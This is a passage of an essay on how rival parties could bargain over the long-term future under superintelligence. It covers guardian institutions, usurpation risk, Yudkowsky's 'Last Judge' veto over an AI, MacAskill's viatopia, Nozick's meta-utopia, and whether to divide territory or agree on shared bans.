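Suppose that two parties expect 60 each from a fight, as before, and that reflection would lead to a compromise worth 80 to both. They create a guardian to enforce the wait while they reflect. Most of its officers support A, and with probability c they seize control and impose A's best future. The arrangement is worth 80 + 20c to A and 80 − 60c to B. If c is 10 percent, A gets 82 and B gets 74, so both are much better off than if they had fought. B should accept any risk up to one in three. But B loses 0.6 points for every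 percentage point that c rises, so the two parties will compete over who gets appointed. If the likely usurper is instead an outsider whose future is worth nothing to either party, both should refuse the arrangement once the risk is above 25 percent.

People have less to gain from overseeing an AI if they can veto the outcome but not choose it. Yudkowsky would forbid programmers to steer the AI once it was running, but would let them, or a "Last Judge" chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, switch it off before the final, irrevocable step. Whoever held this veto could still influence the outcome by rejecting successive versions, so Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts.

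The length of the wait also matters, because a guardian with a 1 percent chance of failing each year will probably fail within a century. MacAskill thinks that superintelligence could do the thinking so quickly that the wait might be short. But people who reflect at human speed would then have to trust the machine's account of what they would have concluded.

MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep many futures open and to be hard to overturn. These requirements conflict if someone later wants a future that the institutions forbid. One reader of his essay would like society never to settle on a final answer. That would prevent people from locking in a mistake, but whatever keeps the question open would have to last forever, and people with a definite idea of the best future might never get to build it.

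### Divide the future, or decide it together?

The parties could also agree to live by different ideals. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a "meta-utopia", in which many communities each pursue their own ideal, nobody can impose theirs on anyone else, and people are free to leave. MacAskill mentions the meta-utopia as one possible form of viatopia. It resembles Drexler's hope for many compatible policies instead of one pattern for the whole world.

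Yudkowsky thinks that people should decide together first and divide things up later, if at all. He calls division a one-way hatch because a united humanity can choose to give each person control of their own share, but people with separate shares can't easily change the rules between them. Division also requires some joint decisions from the start, such as who counts as an individual. If an AI extended the wishes of a six-month-old baby without assuming that babies should grow up, the baby might become something very strange, because nothing in its mind yet aims at becoming an adult.

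Division works well for people with modest or local aims. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes someone who will be satisfied if her own part of the universe is as she wants it and the rest contains nothing she finds morally repugnant. Borders make the first condition easy to meet, but not the second.

The person described earlier counts good and bad star systems separately, with limits of 1 and −1. If her side fills half the universe with good systems and the other side fills its half with bad ones, the result is worth about 0 to her. Tossing a coin for the whole universe is also worth about 0. But if the two sides divide the universe and both agree to ban whatever makes the bad systems bad, the result is worth almost 1. People who object to bad things wherever they happen therefore need a common rule far more than territory.

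A joint decision about the future doesn't guarantee a ban on torture. Yudkowsky worries that a selfish majority might let anyone with enough computing power use it however they like, including to create innocent minds and torture them. Among the voters, this rule would harm only the minority who cared about those minds. That minority would do best to accept a smaller territory in exchange for a ban, if the others will agree.

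Each ban also takes something from somebody else's best future, so bans are easiest to agree on when they are few and take little from the other side. The welfarist would like to ban predation everywhere, and the preservationist would like to ban human interference with wild nature anywhere. They might both agree to leave lifeless planets lifeless, since this creates no new prey and leaves the planets as people found them. On Earth, where wolves already hunt deer, the two bans conflict.
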